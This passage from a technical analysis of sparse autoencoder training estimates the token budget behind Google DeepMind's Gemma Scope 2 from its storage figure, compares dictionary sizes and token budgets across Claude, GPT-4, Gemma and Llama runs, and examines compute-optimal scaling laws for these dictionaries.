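Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says producing the suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. If most of this was activations, dividing it by the bytes stored per token gives roughly the number of tokens.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists the number of layers and the residual stream length for the four larger models. The 270M model's layer count of 18 comes from *llama : add 18-layer model type for Gemma 3-270m*, an update to the llama.cpp program for running language models. Its residual stream length of 640 comes from a discussion on Google's page for the model. The last column assumes four sites per layer and 4 bytes per number.

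| Model | Layers | Activation length | Megabytes per token (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 0.18 |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 0.48 |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 1.39 |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 2.95 |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 5.33 |
| All five | 188 | – | 10.34 |

The fourth site is the input to the MLP, which the transcoders need. The estimate is then

110 × 10¹⁵ bytes / 10.34 × 10⁶ bytes per token ≈ 10.6 billion tokens

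This is an inference, not a reported figure. It assumes that:

- all 110 petabytes are activations from the base models
- Google saved the same number of tokens for every model, layer and site
- every site has activations as long as the residual stream
- Google kept the first suite's 4 bytes per number

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Estimate (billion tokens) |
|---|---|
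| None | 10.6 |
| Actual attention-output lengths where known | 11.0 |
| Three sites instead of four | 14.2 |
| Five sites, with a separate copy of the transcoders' targets | 8.5 |
| "Petabytes" means pebibytes | 12.0 |
| Instruction-tuned models take up half the storage | 5.3 |
| 2 bytes per number | 21.3 |

The attention output lengths come from *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) and Google's page for the 270M model. The 27B model's attention output, for example, has 4,096 numbers instead of 5,376. This difference hardly matters compared with the number of bytes and the share taken by the instruction-tuned models.

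The first suite can be used to test the method because its storage and token budgets are both public. Dividing its 20 PiB by the bytes per token for three sites in the 2B and 9B models gives 8.9 billion tokens. Most of its dictionaries were trained on 4 or 8 billion, so the estimate is about the right size, and the excess reflects spare tokens and a few longer runs. If the new suite has a similar excess, its estimate would fall from 10.6 billion to about 9.5 billion.

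Storage grew 4.9-fold between the two suites, and bytes per token grew 4.1-fold. Most of the increase therefore comes from covering more layers and larger models rather than from more tokens.

The earlier schedule would also fit within the total. Saving 8 billion tokens at every site takes 83 petabytes. Another 8 billion for the million-latent dictionaries would add 1.7 petabytes, because those dictionaries exist for only four residual-stream layers per model. That would leave about 25 petabytes for chat data and spare tokens. The storage total is therefore not enough to determine whether the widest dictionaries trained for longer than the others.

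The number of tokens used in training may also differ from the number stored. Koriagin and colleagues found that dictionaries could be trained on the same saved activations many times with little loss, so a run could have used more tokens than Google saved. A run could also have stopped before reaching the end of the data.

Google DeepMind's round numbers may be quite imprecise. It announced that it had trained "over 1 trillion total parameters", but the single-layer dictionaries at every layer have about 7 trillion by my count of the published widths, sparsity levels and versions.

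### Finetuning dictionaries for the chat models

An instruction-tuned model has the same layers and activation dimensions as its base model, so a dictionary trained on one can run on the other without conversion. McDougall and colleagues continued training the base-model dictionaries on chat data. They took user prompts from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M and generated the replies with the corresponding Gemma models.

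This still requires new activations, because the two models have different weights and produce different vectors from the same text. But the dictionary starts with directions that mostly still work, so training only has to adjust them and find whatever chat finetuning added. The researchers report faster convergence and more stable sparsity. They do not say how many tokens they used to finetune the dictionary.

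The size of the chat collections suggests that the token count was much smaller than in the main runs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations. If each supplied 1,000 tokens, a single pass would give 1 billion tokens, which would take up about 10 petabytes across all the models and sites. The storage-based estimate for the base models would then fall from 10.6 billion to 9.6 billion tokens. The 1 billion figure is not an upper limit, because Google could have generated several replies to each prompt.

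Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map plus a constant between the residual streams of a small model and a larger one. They used it to convert the small model's dictionary into a starting point for the larger model's, which could halve the compute needed for training. Starting a chat model's dictionary from the base model's could reduce compute by at least as much, because the two models should be more alike than models of different sizes, but McDougall and colleagues do not report a comparison with training from scratch. How well this works depends on how much finetuning changes the model. Base dictionaries worked poorly on the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights finetuning had changed by an unusually large amount.

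Starting from the base dictionary also lets researchers compare each latent before and after finetuning. But the number of latents stays the same, so learning a concept found only in chats requires repurposing an existing latent.

### Why multi-layer dictionaries are so large

When a concept persists through many layers, single-layer dictionaries represent it repeatedly. A crosscoder instead uses one set of latents for several layers. In Google's version, each latent reads the residual stream at one of the four chosen layers and helps reconstruct it at that layer and the later chosen ones. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, work similarly but predict MLP outputs.

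Suppose a multi-layer dictionary covers L layers, with F latents reading from each and activations of length d. Each latent needs one encoder vector. A latent at the first layer also needs L decoder vectors, one for every layer it writes to. A latent at the second needs L − 1, and so on down to one. The number of parameters is therefore

F·d·[L + L(L + 1)/2] = F·d·L(L + 3)/2

For large L, this grows with the square of the number of layers. The table shows the number of vectors needed for one latent per layer.

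| Layers | Multi-layer dictionary | Separate single-layer dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 26 (all of the 1B model) | 377 | 52 |
| 62 (all of the 27B model) | 2,015 | 124 |

The growth is quadratic only if F stays fixed. With a fixed total number of latents shared among the layers, it is roughly linear.

McDougall and colleagues do not specify whether the widths of their cross-layer transcoders are totals or apply to each layer. If 262,144 is the total for the 1B model, the transcoder has about 4.4 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion in the model itself (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). If it is the number per layer, the transcoder has 114 billion. Under either reading, keeping the same number of latents per layer for the 27B model would require about 25 times as many parameters, because that model has more layers and longer activation vectors. This would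 explain why Google limited the 27B model to crosscoders on four layers.

With dense arithmetic, computation also grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth with a version of OpenAI's sparse kernels, which skip the decoder vectors of inactive latents. They also split the decoder across many chips. The paper is not entirely clear about which released dictionaries benefited from the kernels. According to the introduction, the kernels made multi-layer training practical, but an appendix says that the final release contains only JumpReLU dictionaries and that extending the kernels to JumpReLU was not worthwhile. It also says that the researchers typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, which may explain the difference.

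### Building them from single-layer latents

To save compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized multi-layer dictionaries from latents they had already trained. Their use of Matryoshka training made this easier. It requires the first latents in the list to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest, so latents near the start tend to be more general and more often active.

The researchers first tried taking the start of each layer's list and joining the pieces, but this selected nearly the same concept at several layers. Their final method avoids most of these duplicates:

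1. Take latents from the start of the list for the earliest layer.
2. For each one, find the latents in later layers whose encoder directions best match its decoder direction, and cross them off.
3. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that remain.
4. Train the combined dictionary, beginning with a high L0 and reducing it to the target over 50,000 steps, or 205 million tokens.

This requires vectors from the same token at every layer, but not a new kind of text or a different language model, as finetuning for chat does. Google could reuse its saved activations if it had shuffled every layer's files in the same order, but the paper does not say whether it did. A cross-layer transcoder for the 1B model also needs the MLP inputs and outputs from 26 layers, which take up 240 kilobytes per token at 4 bytes per number, 52 times as much as a residual-stream autoencoder needs at one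 layer.

McDougall and colleagues report that this method shortens training, partly because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to run in parallel. They also found that a crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, and concluded that the single-layer latents were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed to learn. Training may instead have settled near its starting point when a better solution lay further away. The paper does not compare the result with a crosscoder trained from random values on the same number of tokens, a test that would help distinguish these explanations.

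## The runs side by side

*Llama Scope* includes a table comparing its dictionaries with those for Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, which covers models, training text, sites, widths and activation functions, but not training tokens. The table below adds training tokens and Gemma 3, and describes the largest single-layer autoencoder in each effort. R marks a figure published for that run, D a figure calculated from published ones, and E an estimate from indirect evidence.

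| Model | Sites | Largest dictionary | Tokens for it | Tokens per latent | Active latents per token | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 (R) | 33.6 million (R) | undisclosed | unknown | under 300 (R) | 65% (R) |
| GPT-4 | 1 (R) | 16 million (R) | 40 billion (R) | 2,400 (D) | undisclosed | 7% (R) |
| Gemma 2 | 207 (D) | 1.05 million (R) | 16 billion (R) | 15,300 (D) | 73 and 207 in two versions (R) | no overall figure |
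| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 (D) | 131,072 (R) | undisclosed; 1.6 billion (E) | 12,200 (E) | 50 (R) | target of about 10% (R) |
| Gemma 3 | 564 (D) | 1.05 million (R) | undisclosed; about 10 billion (E) | about 10,000 (E) | targets of 10, 50 and 150 (R) | no overall figure |

The site counts leave out transcoders, and the Gemma rows cover base models only. The two estimated budgets are much less certain than the reported ones. The Llama figure comes from a replication script, and the Gemma 3 figure comes from a storage total that is also consistent with any budget from 5 to 21 billion tokens.

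### Later runs with published budgets

Latent and token counts are both public for a few runs from 2025 and 2026 on models with at least 8 billion parameters or on commercial models of undisclosed size.

| Model | Year | Latents | Tokens | Tokens per latent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (cross-layer transcoder) | 2025 | 30 million | about 16 billion | 533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | about 1 million | 0.8 billion | 763 |
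| Llama 3.1 8B | 2026 | about 128,000 | 1.28 billion | 10,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2026 | 32,768 | 5 million | 153 |

The Llama 70B dictionaries come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They were trained on the residual stream at layer 40 of 80, using Wikipedia articles cut into entries of at most 128 tokens. Llama 70B is by far the largest open model in these two tables, but its dictionaries have the smallest token budget because they were meant to be comparable with those for other models rather than to give a thorough inventory of one.

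The Haiku ratio is not directly comparable to the others, because a cross-layer transcoder uses vectors from every layer for each token. Its 16 billion tokens therefore supply many times 16 billion vectors.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained dictionaries on even larger models. According to its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, a useful autoencoder on a smaller model needs tens of millions of tokens, and larger models need more because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions. The smaller-model figure is hundreds of times less than Google DeepMind used for Gemma 2, so Goodfire's standard for "useful" must be much lower than the one Google DeepMind set itself.

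There is some evidence that small token budgets are enough to score well on standard tests. In one set of runs from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), going from 5 million to 50 million randomly chosen tokens raised the preserved share of the model's predictive ability from 97.2% to 97.7% and the automated interpretability score from 0.659 to 0.671. However, these dictionaries had about 1,900 to 2,000 active latents per token, far more than any in the main table, which makes reconstruction easier. The paper also warns that good scores do not guarantee that another run would find the same features.

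### One large dictionary or many small ones

Anthropic and OpenAI each trained dictionaries with millions of latents at one site in a proprietary model. The groups working on open models trained much smaller dictionaries at dozens or hundreds of sites. More recent suites for Alibaba's open Qwen models follow the second pattern. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with 32,768 to 131,072 latents per dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds attention and MLP outputs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but covers only layers 0 to 8 of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters.

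The cost of running a very large model probably contributes to the split at least as much as who is allowed to download it. DeepSeek R1 is open and has 671 billion parameters, but Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced only two autoencoders for it. One was trained on a custom reasoning dataset and the other on a public collection of mathematical reasoning, according to the release page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. The largest models with suites covering every layer have about 35 billion parameters.

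The five efforts rank differently by total latents than by largest dictionary. The calculated totals below count each combination of model, site, layer and width once, and again exclude transcoders and instruction-tuned Gemma models.

| Model | Dictionaries | Largest | All latents | Largest as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,208 | 1.05 million | 182 million | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 | 33.6 million | 38.8 million | 86% |
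| Gemma 2 | 425 | 1.05 million | 33.5 million | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 16.8 million | 18.0 million | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 192 | 131,072 | 15.7 million | 0.8% |

GPT-4 drops from second place to fourth. It would be last if Llama Scope's transcoders were counted, because they would bring Llama Scope's total to 21 million latents. Counted the same way, Qwen-Scope has about 25.8 million latents, but none of its dictionaries is larger than Llama Scope's largest. The GPT-4 row omits small experimental dictionaries.

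A suite's total number of latents is a poor guide to how many different concepts it contains. A concept that persists in the residual stream can have separate latents at each layer, in each dictionary width at that layer, and in each model of the family. Lieberum and colleagues note that many of Gemma Scope's 30 million latents probably overlap.

*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) supports this with an experiment on three small Pythia models, which have 160 million to 1 billion parameters. It used the angles between activations at different layers to group similar layers, then trained one dictionary for each group. This cut training compute by up to half and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The shared dictionaries also left less variance unexplained than smaller dictionaries trained separately on every layer with the same total compute (10.8% against 11.5% for the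 smallest model, and 18.2% against 18.8% for the largest). Neighbouring layers must therefore have many directions in common, although the experiment did not measure what fraction of Gemma Scope's latents are duplicates.

A single dictionary of 16 million latents does not repeat concepts across layers, so more of its latents can represent rare ones. If the frequency rule from Sonnet holds elsewhere, how rare a concept a dictionary can represent depends on its own live latents, not on those at other sites. The GPT-4 design is therefore better for finding rare concepts, but tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer requires dictionaries at many layers, even if most of them miss rare concepts.

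The two designs can need similar amounts of compute. For a given activation length, training compute is proportional to latents multiplied by tokens. This product is 6.7 × 10¹⁷ for the large GPT-4 dictionary and would be about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ for all 425 Gemma 2 autoencoders together if each had only one version. With an estimated 5.6 sparsity versions of each, the Gemma Scope total is 1.7 × 10¹⁸, about 2.5 times that of the GPT-4 dictionary.

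### Why the figures are not directly comparable

Anthropic and OpenAI call a latent dead if it is not active in 10 million tokens. Llama Scope used a window of 100,000 tokens and describes about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory. A latent that is active once per million tokens on average has a 90% chance of being inactive throughout the shorter window and almost no chance of being inactive throughout the longer one. In Llama Scope's test of its training schedule at layer 15, almost all latents were active at least once in a million tokens, so a longer window can greatly reduce the inactive share.

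Llama Scope's short window for identifying dead latents is reasonable because its dictionaries are small. With 50 latents active per token, 100,000 tokens produce 5 million activations, an average of 38 for each of 131,072 latents. If GPT-4's dictionary has 32 active latents per token, its much longer window provides an average of only 19 per latent. Llama Scope's window would be too short for GPT-4's dictionary, because it would contain 3.2 million activations for 16.8 million latents, and at least 81% of the latents would count as dead no matter how well training had gone.

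The GPT-4 run used passages of at most 64 tokens, while Llama Scope used documents of up to 1,024. A billion tokens therefore come from at least 15.6 million passages in the GPT-4 run, but could come from fewer than a million documents in Llama Scope. The shorter passages probably cover more topics.

Passage length also affects the average reconstruction error. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. The first ten tokens are 16% of a 64-token passage but 1% of a 1,024-token one, so an average over short passages includes a larger share of low-error tokens.

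**Active latents.** The Sonnet dictionaries use ReLU with an L1 penalty, which allows many weak activations. Llama Scope compared that method with TopK, which reduced active latents from around 150 to 50 with reconstruction as good or better. Sonnet's count of under 300 could therefore correspond to a much smaller one in a TopK dictionary.

To normalize reconstruction error, Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. The formula in *Llama Scope* divides it by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the average. If the average activation accounts for half of the mean squared length, a reconstruction that leaves 30% unexplained by the first measure leaves only 15% by Llama Scope's formula. Gao et al. also rescaled every activation to the same length, whereas the others used one scaling factor per site,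 which gives long activations more influence on the loss.

A dictionary of about a million latents has 1,638 times as many latents as activation dimensions for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 195 times as many for the largest. Even the same expansion factor would not guarantee the same coverage. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active latents. Their result covers only one family, but it suggests that a million latents on a 2-billion-parameter model may not be equivalent to a million on a frontier model.

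### Living latents and activations per latent

Sonnet's largest dictionary has more latents in total than GPT-4's, but fewer living ones, 11.7 million against 15.6 million. Each billion training tokens works out to 30 tokens per latent for Sonnet's dictionary and 60 for GPT-4's. Per living latent, the figures are 85 for Sonnet's and 64 for GPT-4's.

Counting activations per latent changes the comparison even more. The figures below multiply tokens per latent by the number of latents active per token, and they average over all latents, including dead ones.

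| Dictionary | Tokens per latent | Active latents per token | Activations per latent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 16 million | 2,400 | 32, if at the low end | 76,000 |
| GPT-4, 16 million | 2,400 | 512, if at the high end | 1.2 million |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1 million | 15,300 | 73 | 1.1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1 million | 15,300 | 207 | 3.2 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 12,200 (estimate) | 50 | 610,000 |
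| Gemma 3, 1 million | 10,000 (estimate) | 10 | 100,000 |
| Gemma 3, 1 million | 10,000 (estimate) | 150 | 1.5 million |

The sparser Gemma 2 version has six times as many tokens per latent as the GPT-4 dictionary. Depending on GPT-4's unpublished k, it could have fifteen times as many activations per latent or no more than GPT-4. The sparsest Gemma 3 dictionary has about four times as many tokens per latent as GPT-4's, but its activations per latent are close to the low GPT-4 figure.

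Counting only living latents raises the GPT-4 figures by about 8%, to 82,000 and 1.3 million activations per latent, because few latents had died. It nearly triples the Sonnet figure. A billion tokens would give at most 8,900 activations per latent, but up to 26,000 per living latent. The Llama figure is too low because it ignores the early part of training, when more than 50 latents were active per token.

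Some of the extra activations at a high L0 may be too weak to contribute much to a latent's training, so more activations are not always better. The measure is most informative when comparing dictionaries trained with the same sparsity method and a similar L0.

### What a paper would have to report

To make one run comparable with another, a paper would have to give at least:

- the dictionary size, the number of living latents and the number of tokens used to test for activity
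- the training site and the length of its activations
- the token budget, and the number of distinct activations if the run repeated any
- the average number of active latents, including any change during training
- the source of the text and the maximum passage length
- the reconstruction error, its formula and the text used to measure it

Readers can use these figures to calculate tokens per latent, activations per latent, the expansion factor and approximate training compute. Templeton and colleagues, *Llama Scope* and McDougall and colleagues leave out the token budget, so readers can calculate at most the expansion factor for those runs.

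Ghilardi and colleagues report training on 1 billion tokens from the Pile in passages of 1,024 tokens, with 128 active latents and an expansion factor of 16. Since Pythia-160M has activations of length 768, each of its dictionaries has 12,288 latents. That gives about 81,400 training tokens per latent, and each latent is active about 10.4 million times on average. When several layers shared a dictionary, each training activation came from one randomly chosen layer in the group, so each layer in a group of four would have supplied about 250 million activations.

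## Dividing a compute budget between latents and tokens

The same amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer. The groups compared above chose ratios from fewer than 1,000 tokens per latent to more than 200,000. Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for the split that gives the lowest loss, which is called compute-optimal training.

### The method

1. Train dictionaries of many sizes and record the loss of each throughout training.
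2. For each level of compute, find the dictionary with the lowest loss, and note its number of latents and the tokens it has used so far.
3. Plot these values against compute on logarithmic axes and fit straight lines.

A straight line is a power law when both axes are logarithmic. The method gives three power laws, which describe the lowest loss, the best number of latents and the best number of tokens as functions of the compute budget. It comes from work on language models, including *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

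*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes two versions of the second step. One takes the lowest loss that any run reached at each compute level. The other fits a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size and takes the parabola's minimum, which can fall between two tested sizes. If both versions use the same runs, agreement between them is weak confirmation.

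Since the compute for an autoencoder is proportional to n·T, the exponents for latents and tokens add up to one:

n ∝ C^a, T ∝ C^b, a + b = 1

If the numbers of latents and tokens both scale as compute to the power 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute allows ten times as many of each, so the number of tokens per latent stays the same. If the exponent is 0.55 for latents and 0.45 for tokens, the same increase allows 12.6 times as many latents and 7.9 times as many tokens, and the number of tokens per latent falls by 37%.

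### Anthropic's two studies

In April 2024, Anthropic applied the method to the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The researchers varied only the number of latents and the number of training steps. Their loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, but other weights gave qualitatively similar results. They warned that the details probably depend on the model, the layer and the training settings.

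A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported the same kind of study on Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and training steps both grew as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster, though the researchers cautioned that this might change at higher budgets. If the trend holds, the best number of tokens per latent falls as runs get larger, so a ratio taken from a small run would be too high for a large one.

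The published plots lack units, so nobody can read a token count from them.

The Sonnet study used a single learning rate for the whole grid. It then varied the rate at several of the best settings, found that the best rate fell as a power law in compute, and extrapolated to the larger runs. The fixed rate may therefore have worsened some runs in the grid and distorted the exponents. Dead latents could also have caused error. If they were rare in the smaller runs, extrapolating from those runs would have overestimated the performance of the 34M dictionary, where 65% of latents died.

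Quite different splits can also produce almost the same loss. Anthropic mentions cases in which halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, which takes the same compute, changed the squared error and L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%. The loss therefore gives little reason to prefer one of those dictionaries, although the difference in active latents might matter a lot to people trying to interpret them.

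### OpenAI's fit for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues took over Anthropic's method but used only the reconstruction error as the loss, because TopK already fixes the number of active latents. Their fit for GPT-4 is

normalized MSE = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| C | Part that falls with compute | Normalized MSE |
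|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The plotted runs lie roughly in the range of the first three rows, so the last row is an extrapolation far beyond them. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about a third of the part that falls with compute, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The smallest dictionaries did not follow the trend.

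This formula predicts the loss but not the number of latents or tokens needed to reach it. Outsiders also cannot convert C into operations, because GPT-4's pretraining compute is not public.

The curve also depends on how OpenAI trained the dictionaries. To stay stable at high learning rates, the GPT-4 runs needed gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Clipping substantially affected the loss at a given amount of compute, but not the loss at convergence.

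### The error that compute does not remove

As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches 0.09. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. They included one because it substantially improved the fit.

They tentatively suggest that activations mix more and less structured components, and that the least structured are very hard to compress into a few latents. They tested this with random noise of 768 dimensions, the same length as GPT-2 small's activations. For dictionaries trained to convergence, the error on noise fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on the real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for real activations and 34 million times as many for noise. Error that falls as slowly as it does on noise looks constant over any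 practical range of dictionary sizes.

The estimate of 0.09 for irreducible error is uncertain, because OpenAI's separate formula for GPT-4 dictionaries trained to convergence gives a higher floor, 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512. That floor stays above 0.09 for every number of active latents in the tested range.

Zaher and colleagues suggest the cause may be that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. They trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces, varying curvature separately from intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways a point can move along the surface). Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly wider dictionaries reduced the error, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width.

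In Gemma 2, the same geometric measures helped predict how much each layer gained from a wider dictionary, even for layers left out of the fit. OpenAI's law comes from a single layer, so the best split for that layer may not suit others. The Gemma data cannot be used to find the best split for each layer, because Google DeepMind used only one token budget for each dictionary width.

### A law with separate terms for latents and tokens

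Koriagin and colleagues fitted a law to the 96 runs of their main Llama 3.1 8B experiment. When no activations repeat, their law for the share of variance explained is

EV = 0.760 − 0.328·n^(−0.486) − 0.440·T^(−0.477)

The constants match the measurements if n is in thousands of latents and T in millions of tokens. The second term is the penalty for too few latents and the third for too little data.

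The best split follows from this. Write the two penalties as A·n^(−α) and B·T^(−β). With n·T fixed, increasing n by 1% means reducing T by about 1%. At the best split, the improvement from the extra latents exactly cancels the harm from the lost tokens:

α·A·n^(−α) = β·B·T^(−β)

Combining this with n·T ∝ C gives

n ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), T ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

More of any additional compute should go to latents if the penalty for having too few latents shrinks more slowly than the penalty for having too few tokens, and to tokens if it shrinks faster. For Llama, the exponents are 0.495 for latents and 0.505 for tokens, so both should grow at almost the same rate. Anthropic found that latents should grow faster than tokens for Sonnet. If Sonnet follows a law of the same form, its penalty for too few latents shrinks more slowly.

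The fitted constants imply a best split of about 1,900 tokens per latent, or 250 million tokens for 128,000 latents. Koriagin and colleagues do not calculate this split, but their measurements allow a partial check. Each pair of rows in the table uses the same training compute.

| Latents | Tokens | Tokens per latent (calculated) | Best variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.28 billion | 80,000 | 65.3% |
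| 32,000 | 640 million | 20,000 | 68.0% |
| 32,000 | 1.28 billion | 40,000 | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 640 million | 10,000 | 70.0% |
| 64,000 | 1.28 billion | 20,000 | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 640 million | 5,000 | 71.1% |

In every pair, the wider dictionary did better despite being trained on half as many tokens. Its advantage shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.8 as tokens per latent fell, which suggests the best ratio is below 10,000.

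The exact figure of 1,900 is less reliable. The law fits worst at the smallest token budget, where the wide dictionaries are undertrained. For 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens, it predicts 68.5%, but the measured value was 67.3%. This suggests that the law underestimates the harm from short training and that the best ratio is higher, perhaps a few thousand. The grid also has only one run per setting.

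The GPT-4 autoencoder's ratio of 2,400 is in this region, while Gemma Scope's ratios of 15,300 to 244,000 are well above it. The comparison is loose because the models and sparsity levels differ. Training a narrow dictionary for a long time can make sense even if it is not compute-optimal, because a narrow dictionary needs less storage and less compute to run, and many people were going to download Gemma Scope.

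The Llama law also predicts much larger gains from additional compute. At the best split, the error above the floor falls as C^(−0.24), so halving it takes about 18 times as much compute, compared with 3,800 times for GPT-4. Part of this difference may come from the floors, which are 0.24 for Llama and 0.09 for GPT-4. A higher floor leaves less error to remove, and the remainder appears to shrink faster.

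These calculations leave out the compute needed to produce the activations. With fresh activations, this compute is more than half of the total for a dictionary of 128,000 latents, even if Llama runs only up to the layer being studied. Including it would favour fewer tokens and more latents.

Reusing activations changes the balance again. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula by which training on 160 million stored activations eight times, for a budget of 1.28 billion, would roughly halve the total compute for this dictionary. For 16,000 latents and 20 million stored activations, the total would fall by a factor of about nine. They did not measure running times.

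### Whether low loss is the right goal

Gao and colleagues call compute-optimal training "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People use a language model for its predictions, so its prediction loss measures something they want. Researchers train an autoencoder for its latents and don't need its reconstruction, because they already have the original activation.

A wider dictionary also makes reconstruction easier because the choice of active latents can carry more information. With 32 active latents, that choice can carry about 330 bits if there are 16,384 latents to choose from, and about 650 bits if there are 16.8 million. Some of the improvement from width may come from this extra capacity. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide dictionary could assign a separate latent to every possible activation, which would give zero error with one active latent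 per token but explain nothing about the activations.

Anthropic had already defended using loss on practical grounds. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, fewer active latents per token and fewer dead ones. They had little confidence that this loss was the best measure, and thought a different penalty weight or objective might work better. The April study added that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at a large enough scale, so researchers should still inspect latents directly. When Anthropic tested TopK and Gated autoencoders that June, it wanted to make sure that better reconstruction did not come with less interpretable latents.

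A dictionary with one latent for every activation would also get an excellent score on Anthropic's loss, even though that loss includes a sparsity penalty. If every direction has length one and the biases are zero, the sum of the latent values cannot be smaller than the length of the reconstructed vector, and this dictionary reaches that minimum.

The experiments partly support both sides. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally recovered known concepts better and had latents that were easier to explain. For a fixed number of active latents, lower reconstruction error also meant less damage to the model's predictions. But wider Gemma Scope dictionaries had lower error without better probing scores. In tests by Koriagin and colleagues, using more distinct activations improved reconstruction but barely changed probing accuracy, and feature absorption got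 worse in the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Loss therefore seems to be a better guide to how much of the activation a dictionary captures than to whether its latents match concepts.

Some failures would remain at any level of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no reconstruction-based objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Gao and colleagues prefer to train past the compute-optimal point but stop before convergence.

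### What the additional latents learn

A smooth scaling law might also hide a change in what the latents represent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) first consider a simple case where each feature needs one latent and the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The best dictionary with n latents learns the n most common features, so the loss from the remaining features falls as n^(−α). This reproduces the observed power law and agrees with the order in which the Sonnet dictionaries seemed to learn concepts.

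Some features may need more than one latent. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as m^(−β) when m latents share it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to n. If β is smaller, it grows only as

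n^((1+β)/(1+α))

and most of the additional latents go to features that the dictionary already has. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The total loss follows a power law in both cases, so a good fit does not reveal which one applies.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case describes real dictionaries. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope's latents are active, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their own definition. Their best evidence against the bad case is that the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension when artificial features varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic. They also found few latents that pointed in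 almost the same direction as another in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined, whereas heavy subdivision of common features should produce many.

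## Tokens needed to train a dictionary to convergence

Compute-optimal training stops a run while its loss is still falling. When Gao and colleagues instead trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 to convergence, the number of tokens required grew more slowly than the number of latents:

T ∝ n^0.6 for GPT-2 small

T ∝ n^0.65 for GPT-4

With the GPT-4 exponent of 0.65, doubling the number of latents requires 1.57 times as many tokens. A dictionary with 128 times as many latents needs about 23 times as many tokens (128^0.65), or 18% as many tokens per latent, and about 3,000 times as much training compute. With the GPT-2 exponent, the same increase in latents would require about 18 times as many tokens.

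### How OpenAI measured the exponents

The researchers treated a run as converged once its loss was within a small tolerance, ε, whose value they did not give. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant throughout a run. They also tried several schedules that lower it over time, but none consistently reduced the tokens needed. They averaged over dictionaries with different numbers of active latents to get the two exponents.

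The result depends heavily on the learning rate. One of their experiments covers six dictionary sizes, each with seven learning rates:
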